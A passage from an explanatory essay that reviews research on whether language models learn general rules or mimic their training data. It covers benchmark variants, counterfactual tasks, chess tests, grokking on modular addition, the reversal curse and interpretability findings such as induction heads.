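| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
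| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing names and numbers made little difference to most of these models' scores. But Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on the average set of variants, and that changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. They suggest contamination as one explanation.

Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of these drops could be due to chance. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87 per cent has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that has understood a problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in its score between versions is evidence against understanding. That standard is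 very strict, since a model that mostly follows the right rule could fail it by making an occasional slip. But chance can hardly explain the results with irrelevant clauses, where Gemma2-9b-it's score fell to 22 per cent.

The relevant clauses make a problem harder as well as less familiar. For example, in a problem about the cost of a phone call, they add a second price cut and then a discount on large bills. We would therefore expect accuracy to fall even for a model that reasons. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each added clause, but also that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

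In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It got slightly better at such problems but worse at those with two added clauses. The researchers take this to suggest that more training data won't improve reasoning. That is a lot to infer from one small model and 50 templates, and the experiment tested a narrow kind of fine-tuning, not pretraining on more text.

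The irrelevant clauses are better evidence of template filling. Models tended to turn each statement into an operation, so a mention of a discount became a multiplication whether or not it affected the answer. Showing them eight solved versions of the same problem, none of which needed the extra detail, usually didn't help. Looking for a use for every number may be reasonable, since school problems seldom contain useless ones, but that doesn't excuse every mistake. For example, when one problem asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview took 10 per cent off today's prices.

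### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In GSM-Symbolic, models had to handle several operations at once. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter puzzle. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters, because Alice is also his sister. In general, if Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1.

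The researchers made four versions of the problem with different numbers, none above seven, and gave GPT-4 each version 60 times. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. The pattern was similar whether the prompt asked for careful thought or only the answer.

Control questions, which kept the puzzle's first sentence but changed the question, tested whether the models could handle its separate parts. One asks how many girls there are in total, which also has the answer M + 1 and requires counting Alice as a girl. Models solved all versions of the control questions without large swings in accuracy, so arithmetic and the meaning of "sister" can't have been the problem. The models lacked a reliable way of seeing the family from the brother's side.

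Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their accuracy still varied a lot between versions of the family puzzles. This is odd on any of the three readings of mimicry, because a model with either a template for the puzzle or the rule should be able to handle any small number. Models may have both a right method and a wrong one, such as repeating the number of sisters, and the numbers in the puzzle may affect which one they use.

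### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Researchers can also keep the problem the same and change the rules for solving it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 "counterfactual tasks" in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked models to run programs in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to place chords on a guitar with unusual tuning.

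Another task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 35 and 47, a model first adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine plus three, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83, compared with 82 in base 10. The method is the same in both bases, except that base 9 carries at nine instead of ten.

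A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier check for each task, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from almost perfect in base 10 to almost zero in another base. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

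GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four. A well-practised procedure that works mainly in base 10 seems a more likely explanation than memorisation, which Wu and colleagues propose. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for a model to have stored the answer to each.

Models that did better on an ordinary task usually did better on the altered one too, which suggests that some of the ability carried over. The researchers think a model can both reason and recite on the same task, and they regard the two as ends of a continuum.

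Wu and colleagues also admit that they could not always keep the difficulty constant. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. People might also do worse on the altered tasks, at least under time pressure. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage with enough time, but they did not test this.

### Known and random chess positions

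Of the tests in this section, only one covers models released in 2026. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions, a third of them in each of these groups:

- known positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a large database of games by strong players
- new but ordinary positions, which the researchers reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side
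- random positions, in which they scattered both kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board

Chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The rules are the same in every position, so a model that has learned them should be able to find a legal move anywhere. Yet Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of the known positions, 8.2 per cent of the new ones and 51.6 per cent of the random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 per cent.

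Claude's last figure is probably too high. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 40 per cent of its answers on random positions reached that limit. It made illegal moves in 54.3 per cent of the remaining random positions, though these may not be typical. Both models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

The quality of the moves also fell. Pleiss and colleagues used a strong chess program to estimate how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned 1,000 to any illegal move. Gemini's average loss rose from 14 in known positions to 729 in random ones.

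Pleiss and colleagues also compared GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort. At moderate effort, its average loss was 77 per cent lower in known positions, 85 per cent lower in new ones and 65 per cent lower in random ones. GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on random positions as on known ones, so its percentage improvement per token was much smaller there. They take this to mean that reasoning mostly amplifies memorisation.

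That conclusion depends on measuring the gain as a percentage. In absolute terms, the loss fell by roughly 550 in random positions, from about 850 to 299, but by only 40 in known positions, where there was little room to improve. If the method only helped the model retrieve familiar moves, it should not have improved play so much on boards unlike any in a real game. Even so, a loss of 299 is about as bad as giving away a bishop or knight with every move.

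The positions differ in more than familiarity. Random ones contain more immediate threats, and it may be harder to tell which moves are legal. In one example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 at minimal effort both missed that their own king was in check. The researchers did not test people on the same boards. They supplied each position as a line of text, so some errors may come from misreading the notation. They acknowledge that their results on move quality do not fully separate difficulty from novelty, and they regard the illegal moves as their best evidence.

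Pleiss and colleagues also argue that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70 per cent in known positions but by only 6 per cent in random ones. However, they tested GPT-5 at minimal effort for this comparison, and GPT-5 improved much more at moderate effort. The slowdown may therefore apply only to models that answer with little or no reasoning.

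### Longer puzzles and the collapse to zero

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, is often cited alongside these tests, but it mainly varies how long a puzzle is, not how familiar. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers made this puzzle harder by adding discs, added pieces to three other puzzles in the same way, and compared reasoning models with standard ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3.

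The standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. The Apple researchers conclude that reasoning models have the same fundamental limits as standard models and only reach them at higher difficulty.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes this. It argues that some failures came from limits on how much a model can write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. The human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and thanks readers for catching mistakes in an earlier draft. It isn't an especially careful rebuttal, then, but its arguments can be judged on their merits.

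If a puzzle has no solution, a score of zero on it shows nothing about a model's reasoning, so those results should simply be dropped. The point about length also has force. A Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten, although a short rule produces every one of them. Suppose a model knows the rule and makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will finish seven discs without a mistake in

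0.99^127 ≈ 28 per cent

of attempts, but ten discs in only about 3 in 100,000. Its accuracy would collapse to zero even though it had the right rule throughout. The objection about output limits is narrower, since it can't explain errors on puzzles whose full solution would fit.

None of this affects the finding that reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, or the practical point that 2025 models could not be relied on to carry out very long procedures by writing down every step. But the collapse doesn't show that the models lacked a rule. Nezhurina and colleagues make a similar criticism of tests that vary difficulty and length, so they kept both fixed in the Alice puzzle.

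### Why newer models lose less

Newer or larger models have often lost less accuracy when a problem changed. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly fell when its arithmetic problems had new names and numbers, and o1-preview did well on problems with added relevant clauses, where most smaller models did poorly. This may be because the models learned more general rules, or because their training data now includes problems like the altered ones. A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't show which of these happened.

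GSM1k offers some evidence that models can learn better rules. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral removed test problems from the training data of its largest model alone. They suggest instead that a strong enough model learns to solve elementary problems in general, even if it has also seen the test. This inference is plausible, but it rests on one family of models whose training data they could not inspect.

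A later model that solves the published Alice puzzle may have improved only on that puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions that were public before its release than on versions that appeared afterwards. When Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alice problems, it went from solving none to doing well on all the variations.

Both explanations can be true, because training on many variants is one way for a model to learn a rule. Llama may have learned that a girl's brother has one more sister than she does, which would be a real but narrow rule. Researchers would have to test Llama on problems with the same structure but a different setting, such as friends instead of siblings, to find out how narrow the rule is.

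Keeping the altered problems secret helps only for a while. Zhang and colleagues held back GSM1k to prevent contamination and promised to publish it by June 2025. If they did, a model trained since then could have seen it, and a high score would be weaker evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems than it was in 2024. Randomly generated chess positions avoid this problem because researchers can make new ones for every test. But they are much further from everyday use than school arithmetic problems, so a model that fails on them may still be dependable on the requests people usually make.

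## When does training on examples produce a general rule?

When a commercial model solves an altered puzzle, nobody outside the company can rule out that its training data included something similar. Researchers can avoid this doubt by training small networks on data they made themselves, because they know which cases they left out. If a network gets those cases right, it can't have copied the answers, and the researchers can look inside it for the method it used.

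### Adding on a clock

The best-studied example is modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 7 makes 4, because the count starts again after 12. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic tables and held back part of each table. On modular division, one network got nearly all its training examples right within about 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the held-back examples. The researchers called this late jump in accuracy grokking.

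In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that one such network had learned to treat numbers as angles. They had trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. It combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

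cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, the position of 4. The network then gives every possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The right answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 score only slightly less, at 0.87. Repeating the calculation with a step size of 150 degrees per hour separates them, because 4 still scores 1 while 3 and 5 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five step sizes.

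Nobody had given the network any trigonometry, so it learned the method from training on examples alone. Because the method also works for pairs the network never saw, it is reasonable to call this rule learning.

The rule also developed more gradually than the jump in accuracy suggests. The network began to build the trigonometric method soon after it had memorised its training sums, but accuracy on unseen sums rose only later, as training removed the memorised answers. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* describes a similar pattern in networks trained on modular arithmetic with many wrong answers mixed in. The larger networks formed a general structure internally, but fitting the wrong answers suppressed it in their output. A network can therefore fail a test on new cases even when it has already learned much of the rule.

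### What favours a rule over a list

The network in Nanda's experiments did not generalise without regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters. Such a penalty is larger for a network that stores thousands of separate answers than for one that learns a single method covering them all. Chollet was referring to this when he described grokking to Patel as memorisation plus regularisation.

The number of examples matters for the same reason, as in Gwern's argument about arithmetic. When Power and colleagues removed training examples, the delay before generalisation grew steeply, and below a certain share of the table the network did not generalise in the time they allowed. With enough examples, a network can learn the rule with hardly any delay.

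Whether training produces a general rule also depends partly on learning speed. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* draws on work by Saxe and Sodhani, who argue that when a network could solve a problem in several ways, it tends to end up using the one it learns fastest. A method that many examples share gets more frequent and more consistent updates than a fact that appears in one example, so the network often learns the method faster.

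Whether a model learns a rule before or after it starts to memorise depends on the data. In grokking, memorisation comes first. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured when generative models learn a rule and when they start to memorise. The models learned simple counting rules in about 1,000 steps, and harder rules took much longer. The start of memorisation depended mostly on the size of the dataset and the capacity of the model, and very little on the rule.

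A network trained repeatedly on a few thousand sums can memorise them before it finds the rule. In pretraining, a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times and can't store all of it, so long delays like those in grokking are probably less typical. Some rare skills may still go through a memorising stage, as modular addition did when Huang's team mixed it into the training text of OLMo models.

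### How many different tasks a network needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that the variety of training tasks can determine whether a transformer memorises or generalises, even when the amount of data stays the same. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained transformers on prompts made of paired input and output numbers. Each prompt used a hidden linear formula, plus some random noise, to produce the outputs, and the network had to predict the next one. They varied the number of different formulas in the training data from a handful to about a million, but trained every network on the same number of prompts.

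Suppose a network has been trained only on examples where the output is 2 or 5 times the input, and a new prompt shows 1 becoming 3 and 2 becoming 6. If the network has memorised those two formulas, it will apply the one that fits better, "2 times", and predict about 8 for an input of 4. If it has learned to fit a line to the examples in the prompt, it will predict about 12.

With few formulas, the networks behaved like the memoriser, which is the best strategy if every future prompt uses one of the training formulas. Somewhere between 16,000 and 33,000 formulas, they began to solve problems with new formulas nearly as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method for fitting lines. Training on more prompts from the same few formulas would not have encouraged this change.

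This is the clearest evidence that variety can produce a general method, which the comparisons of web datasets only suggested. But the result is narrow. Every task had the same form, so the networks learned how to do linear regression, not how to learn in general. The threshold would be different for another kind of task, and nobody knows how to count the "tasks" in a page of ordinary text.

### Grammar or capital letters

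A model gains little from having a rule if it prefers a simpler shortcut. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested how this preference changes with the amount of pretraining data. The researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion.

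They then fine-tuned each version to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every sentence in the positive group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". The model could learn either rule, so they tested it on sentences where the two rules disagreed to see which it had learned. There were 20 such tasks, which paired four grammatical features with five superficial ones, such as sentence length and capital letters.

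Most versions could learn the grammatical features when the examples left no alternative, although two of the four features were hard for versions pretrained on fewer than 100 million words. When the examples fit both the grammatical feature and a shortcut, versions pretrained on up to a billion words mostly learned the shortcut. Only RoBERTa-base favoured grammar with any regularity. It usually didn't rely on the word "the", even when that word predicted the right answer every time, but it still used the shortcut in many other tasks. The models were especially likely to rely on capital letters.

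Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few training examples with ones that contradicted the shortcut. The model pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the examples were of this kind. The models with 10 million and 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and the model with a million words never fully switched. Tu's team found a similar benefit from the exceptions in MNLI.

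These results support the stronger version of claim 1, because more pretraining changed which rule a model learned from the same examples. That change can take a lot of text, since the models could recognise grammatical features long before they tended to base their rules on them. The final step, to RoBERTa-base, may also be due to its more varied text, because the smaller versions were pretrained only on Wikipedia and self-published books.

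### Rules with exceptions

Language has both rules and exceptions. A model that applied the English past-tense rule to every verb would turn "go" into "goed", while one that only memorised verbs could not form the past tense of a new verb. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a learner can both learn the rule and memorise the exceptions.

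In their model, each example is a list of d random numbers, x, with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule,

y = sign(w · x / √d)

where w is a fixed list of weights that the learner has to discover. With probability ε, the label is random. The random labels stand for facts, which a learner can only memorise. Nothing marks which examples are facts, but a good learner has to reproduce all of them and also apply the rule to new cases.

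A linear learner can't do both, because fitting the random labels pulls its weights away from the rule. More flexible learners can. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel methods, which behave like extremely wide networks with a fixed, random first layer. In their analysis, only two properties of the kernel matter: μ₁, the strength of the linear part, which captures the rule, and μ★, the strength of the nonlinear part, which can store individual examples. With a squared-error loss, the learner does as well on the rule as any kernel of this kind can, and recalls every fact, when

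(μ★ / μ₁)² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The storage part should be 0.97 times as strong as the linear part if 10 per cent of the labels are facts, and 1.21 times as strong if 20 per cent are. A learner with too little storage has to give up some facts to learn the rule as well as possible, and one with too much recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

Memorizing the facts still slows learning of the rule. With a large amount of data, the kernel learner's error on the rule falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times more data cuts the error by a factor of ten. An ideal learner, given the process that generated the labels, would cut it by a factor of a hundred. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can learn the rule that quickly and also recall the facts.

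They also tested the idea on photographs, giving cats and dogs their proper labels and 1,228 pictures of cars random ones. Networks with fixed random features did best on new cats and dogs only when they failed to reproduce many of the car labels. A four-layer network that learned its own features did better on the animals and still reproduced every car's label. The researchers can't explain how training produced such good features, and they don't claim that the extra layers were the cause. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* extends the theory to a simplified transformer, in which one part of the internal representation carries the rule and another carries what is left over.

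The model is far simpler than language, where exceptions often have patterns of their own ("sing" and "ring" both change their vowel). But it removes one common argument for claim 3. A network with enough capacity can both memorise and learn a rule, so evidence that a model has memorised something is not evidence that it has not learned a rule, though people often treat it that way.

### A definition of pattern matching

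"Pattern matching" is usually too vague to test. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give it a precise meaning, using tasks such as a two-step lookup:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

For example, finding the city of Ann's mother takes two steps. "Ann" and "mother" lead to Beth, and "Beth" and "city" lead to Leeds. The training data contains only the whole question and the final answer, so Beth never appears. Suppose Beth is also Carl's sister. If the data gives Leeds as the city of both Ann's mother and Carl's sister, a learner has some evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable. If it then sees that Ann's mother is a baker, it can infer that Carl's sister is a baker too.

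Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and give the same result in all of them. Pattern matching means answering a new question by swapping equivalent fragments until it becomes a question from the training data. The coverage of the data is the set of questions a learner can reach this way, and pattern matching offers no basis for answering questions outside it.

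To test this, they trained GPT-2-style networks on lookup tables filled at random, so there were no other patterns to exploit. With 50 tokens and 10,000 training examples, accuracy on new questions rose with the number of shared contexts supporting the necessary swap. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance (about 1 in 50) no matter how long the networks trained. One shared context was rarely enough, which makes sense because two people can live in the same city and still differ in other ways.

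For a task with n tokens, they proved that the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy within the known parts of the tables grows as n^c, with

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough, and approaches 2.5 as the required evidence grows. In experiments it was 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires about 4.8 times more examples, although each table has only 4 times more entries. With 50 tokens, success came suddenly at around 20,000 examples, out of about 61,000 possible combinations of known entries. That is a lot of data for two tables that have 2,500 entries each.

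Larger networks didn't help, as the exponent stayed the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, a different architecture, gave a value within the predicted range. Writing out the intermediate step reduced the exponent for a three-step lookup from 2.58 to 1.76.

Tasks are harder still when an input affects the answer both directly and through an intermediate result. For example, suppose an address's postcode and country determine its shipping zone, and the price depends on the zone and, because of tax, on the country again. Two addresses in the same zone are then interchangeable only if they are also in the same country. On tasks like this, the networks failed to reach full accuracy even after seeing most of the combinations. After extremely long training, one network reached 96 per cent accuracy, but it had built a separate representation of each intermediate result for each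 "country" instead of a single general one. Writing out the steps reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

This kind of pattern matching goes further than template filling because it lets a model answer combinations it has never seen, but it is not a general rule. Chang and colleagues name two ways to go beyond it. A learner can use a general property of a function, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or it can use the same operation at more than one step. Modular addition has both kinds of structure, which may be why a network could learn it from 30 per cent of the table. Ordinary language also has much of this structure, so the results for random tables show a limit of pattern matching alone, not of language models.

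### Facts learned in one direction

Large language models show one limit that this account predicts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could complete the sentence when it began with the name, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Larger models also failed, as did models whose training included other facts stated in both directions.

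With real facts, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name that parent's celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. This comparison is less clean than the one with invented facts, because the web has much more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

Chang and colleagues use their definition to explain the failure. Nothing in the training data shows that a fact and its reverse are interchangeable, so a learner that relies on swapping fragments can't infer one from the other. But the models could make the inference when the fact was in the prompt, so they had some grasp of the rule and couldn't apply it to facts stored in their parameters. This challenges the view that a low loss means a model has understood its training text. More text solves the problem only for facts that the text states in both directions.

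### Is written reasoning a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Chain of thought means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation shifted each letter 13 places through the alphabet (a Caesar cipher), and the other rotated the string, for example turning ABCD into BCDA. The networks had to apply two operations in a row and write down the result of each.

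The model was perfectly accurate on the kinds of problem it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the test combined the operations in a new way. It also did badly on strings longer or shorter than those in training. Fine-tuning on a small number of the new problems quickly repaired the failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that reflects the training distribution.

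The experiment shows that a network can write out convincing steps without having learned operations that it can recombine. It is much weaker evidence that language models in general reason this way. Training on two operations in a few fixed arrangements does little to make a network learn how to combine operations in general. In the regression experiments, networks also failed on new tasks until the training data included thousands of different tasks. The network also had no other training on letters, lists or instructions, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about all three. Zhao and colleagues chose a narrow training set so that they could control it, but that narrowness may have caused much of the failure.

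### Learning steps that can be recombined

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that ordinary next-token training can produce either behaviour, depending on the data. If the last few tokens determine what can come next, a model learns small steps that it can chain together in new ways. If the next token depends on a large amount of earlier text, the model has to compare the whole context with what it has seen before, which they call pattern recognition.

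Small steps need far less data. Imagine a journey in 20 stages, with two roads to choose from at each stage. There are about a million possible routes but only 40 roads, and a traveller who knows every road can follow any route. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of random routes a learner needs to see, in order to know every road on all but a fraction ε of the routes, is at most

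|E| / ε

where |E| is the number of roads. To cover 95 per cent of the million routes, 800 examples are enough.

We can see roughly why by considering one road at a time. If a fraction p of all routes use a road, n random examples will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and missing it spoils only that fraction of the routes. The expected share of routes spoiled by missing that road is therefore p(1 − p)^n, which is always less than 1/n. Summing over all |E| roads, the expected share of spoiled routes is less than |E|/n.

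Transformers trained on artificial data of this kind behaved much as the theory predicts. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and some reproduced over 95 per cent of the possible paths after seeing as few as one in a hundred billion of them. However, when the researchers disguised the steps by swapping tokens according to their position, the networks needed about as much data as if each disguised step were a separate step. They had learned the steps visible in the text without discovering the simpler structure underneath. The modular-addition network did find a hidden structure, but only after training on one small table thousands of times.

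The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, to solve equations and to answer questions about who believes what in a story. They varied what the model wrote before answering. In this table, the "state" is the current equation or, for stories, where the people and objects currently are and what each person believes.

| Task | What the model wrote first | Accuracy (%) |
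|---|---|---|
| Equations | Nothing | 56.4 |
| Equations | The operations only | 58.7 |
| Equations | Each operation and the new state | 97.3 |
| Stories | The key sentences | 69.4 |
| Stories | Every event, with only the change it caused | 43.8 |
| Stories | Every event and the new state | 86.6 |

Writing out the operations without the resulting equations barely helped. Incorrect working preceded 16.6 per cent of this version's correct answers, which suggests that it often guessed the answer from the equation as a whole. The version that wrote down each new equation never reached a correct answer through incorrect working unless the researchers interfered. It kept most of its accuracy on problems up to the length of the longest in its training data, and its accuracy fell noticeably only on longer ones.

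But it was less robust to interference. When the researchers replaced some of its operations with random ones that had to be undone, it often carried the error forward. With a 20 per cent chance of replacement at each step, it solved 333 problems, while the version that wrote only operations solved 473. A method that depends on every step is more exact but easier to disrupt, so Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing down the state at moderate intervals.

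Finally, they looked for the same structure in larger models. They restricted Qwen3-14B so that it could attend only to the question and its most recent tokens. With 70 recent tokens, it kept 75 per cent of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, although its correct solutions normally ran to about a thousand tokens or more. When it could attend to 70 random earlier tokens instead, it solved none of the problems, so the order and closeness of the tokens clearly matter. But the restriction may not have cut off older text completely, because in a network with many layers, a recent token's representation can hold information from earlier tokens, which can in turn hold information from still earlier ones.

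On this account, mimicry and reasoning aren't mutually exclusive. Each step is a regularity that the model learned from text, as a defender of claim 2 would say, but the model can combine steps in a sequence that no text contains. The account doesn't explain where a step comes from if no training text contains it.

### From small networks to large ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that results from small networks may not hold for large ones. In OLMo, larger models found rules for the rare tasks that smaller ones missed. In Chang's lookups, size made no difference, perhaps because random tables contain no deeper rule for a larger network to find. It is therefore risky to assume either that a failure will disappear with scale or that it will persist.

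Most of the small networks also weren't pretrained, and pretraining affects which rule a network learns. RoBERTa's preference for grammar, for example, appeared only after billions of words. This objection is strongest against Zhao's experiment and doesn't apply to the reversal curse, which Berglund's team found in models with ordinary pretraining.

The successes are as hard to extend to language models as the failures. Modular addition has an exact rule, its examples contain no mistakes, and the network has nothing else to learn, none of which is true of web text. The clock method proves that gradient training can produce a general algorithm, but researchers have to look inside full-size language models to find out whether they contain similar ones.

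## What do language models compute when they answer?

A model that correctly answers 36 + 59 may have memorized that sum, filled in a template or carried out a general procedure, and the answer is the same in each case. Interpretability researchers try to tell which it did by examining the numbers inside the network while it works, as Nanda's team did for addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Full-size language models are harder to study this way because the same parameters are used for thousands of tasks.

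### Reading a feature and changing it

For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called activations, usually a few thousand long. Attention heads move information from one token's position to later positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

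One way to find a feature is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the model's activations alone. If the probe works on new text, the activations must contain information about that property. But this doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is a separate program trained to find it.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small transformer to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop that ends it. With simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time for all seven language models they studied, so the activations contained information about who helped whom. They point out that the experiment couldn't show that the language models relied on this information, because only the small transformer had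 to use it.

Stronger evidence comes from changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have stored that completion whole, or it could combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The researchers found features for Texas at a step between the features for Dallas and the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

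Copying can't explain that result, because the text still mentioned Dallas. The model had an intermediate step where a different state could be substituted, which fits either template filling or rule learning. It also had a shortcut that ran alongside the two steps, so even this short answer came from more than one method.

The same technique gave evidence of planning. Asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features at the line break affected the last word, while changing them at later positions didn't. So a model trained to predict one token at a time sometimes takes later words into account when choosing the next one. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they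 examined, although their tools may have missed some.

These examples are selected successes, so they show that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by replacing the model's MLPs with an approximate substitute built from 30 million features, then tested their findings on the original model. They estimate that this method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism.

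### Induction heads

One of the best understood circuits comes very close to literal mimicry. If a text contains the tokens "Q lamp" and later another "Q", an induction head raises the probability that "lamp" comes next.

The induction head relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it. The activations at "lamp" therefore record that it followed "Q". At the second "Q", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "lamp" into the prediction.

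This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that these heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Such a sequence is very unlikely to have appeared in the training data, so the network must be applying a learned rule for copying from the prompt rather than reproducing training text.

Olsson's team also found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They argued that the heads account for much of this ability. Their evidence was causal for small models without MLPs but mostly correlational for large ones.

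This is the clearest case of rule learning in the section, and it also shows that rule learning implies little about intelligence. The rule is general but simple, and a model following it will continue a repeated mistake just as it would a repeated fact.

### Two paths to 95

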